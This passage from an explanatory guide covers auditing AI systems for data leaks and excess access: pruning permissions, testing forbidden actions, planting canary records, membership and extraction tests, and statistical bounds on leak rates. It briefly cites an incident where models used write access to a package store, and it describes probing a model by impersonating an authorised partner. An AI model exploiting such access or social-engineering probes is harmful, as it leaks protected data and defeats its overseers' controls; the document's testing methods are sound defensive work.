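- The data engineer never changed the evaluation set.
- The release approver never wrote to the released model.

A program that automatically removes unused grants would delete all three, even though they are legitimate. The training job reads checkpoints only after a crash, the evaluation set rarely changes, and the firm releases a model twice a year. If the job crashes once a year on average, at random times, a 90-day log has a 78% chance of showing no crash. The firm would discover the mistake at the next crash, when the job needs to read its checkpoints. It is safer to ask the grant's owner first, then turn rarely used permissions into ones that staff can activate quickly.

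Using a permission doesn't prove that it's needed, either. In OpenAI's July incident, models used their permission to write to the package store, so an audit based on use alone would have kept that permission.

The second check is to attempt each of the 76 forbidden actions from the account that shouldn't be able to do it. The tester should use dummy files so that a successful attempt does no harm. They should also try a permitted action from the same account, because otherwise a misspelt file name could look like a refusal. The forbidden actions should include indirect routes, such as editing an access control list, reusing yesterday's credential or contacting an outside website.

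The tester then picks a released model, whose fingerprint should lead back to a checkpoint, the training run that produced it, the exact code and datasets, the base model, and the people who approved each step. The tester should also trace one letter forward to every dataset, checkpoint, adapter and backup that contains it or was trained on it, because a deletion request requires that list. If a link is missing, the firm should assume that the model was trained on the most restricted data it could have reached.

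### Planting records in the model's training data

Tests with real documents can be hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that removed 100 medical items from a model's stored memory and weights. The score on a membership inference test fell from 0.637 to 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model still answered 73% of questions about the deleted items correctly. It may have retained the items or worked out the answers from general medical knowledge.

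Planted records avoid this problem. Before training, the office adds some invented clients to the payroll folder, each with a random eight-digit reference number. It also creates a matching set that it never uses for training. The numbers can't be inferred from the rest of the data, and the chance of guessing one is 1 in 100 million. Each restricted folder should have its own planted records, so that a leaked number can be traced to its folder.

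After training, the office can run three tests:

- **Membership:** compare the model's error on the planted records with its error on the unused ones. If it is consistently lower on the planted records, the model has retained something about them.
- **Extraction:** give the model the start of each record and ask for the rest many times, not just once. Do the same with the unused records to measure how often the method gives false alarms.
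- **Unauthorised use:** log in as the receptionist through the normal service and ask for the payroll numbers directly, indirectly and while claiming to be the partner. Then ask as the clerk, who should be able to get them. If the clerk can't either, the receptionist's failure shows only that the system doesn't know the numbers.

The last test covers the whole system, including the search program and stored replies. Xu and colleagues describe an audit that planted secrets in 50 chat histories. Deleting only the original messages left up to 20% or 22% of the secrets extractable, depending on the model, because the system had also saved summaries. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved that share, and deleting everything derived from the messages reduced it to zero.

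A search for planted numbers would miss a paraphrased secret, so the office should also plant some invented policies and have a person read the answers.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the office sends 3,000 independent probes as the receptionist and finds no leaks. If each probe had a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

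*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of probes.

| Probes with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks that rate would allow in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The probes must be independent. If the tester wrote 30 questions and produced 100 versions of each by changing the names, all the versions of a question may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 probes count as only 30 tests, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

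The bound also applies only to the kind of probe the office sampled. If all 3,000 were short questions in English, it does not cover long letters, questions in Welsh or requests to draft an email. A general model will receive kinds of input that nobody thought to sample. The bound also covers only the system that was tested. The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, and the office should also repeat the tests after compressing the model or adding an adapter.

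Random probes can miss a leak that an adaptive attacker could find. Suppose only one prompt in a billion makes the model reveal the payroll. The office's 3,000 random probes would have about a 3-in-a-million chance of including such a prompt, and the office would be correct to conclude that the leak rate is below 0.1%. But an attacker can use each answer to choose the next prompt, and can reuse any prompt that works. The office can hire people to attack the system this way and fix any leaks they find. If they find nothing in two weeks, however, no formula can turn that result into a leak rate.
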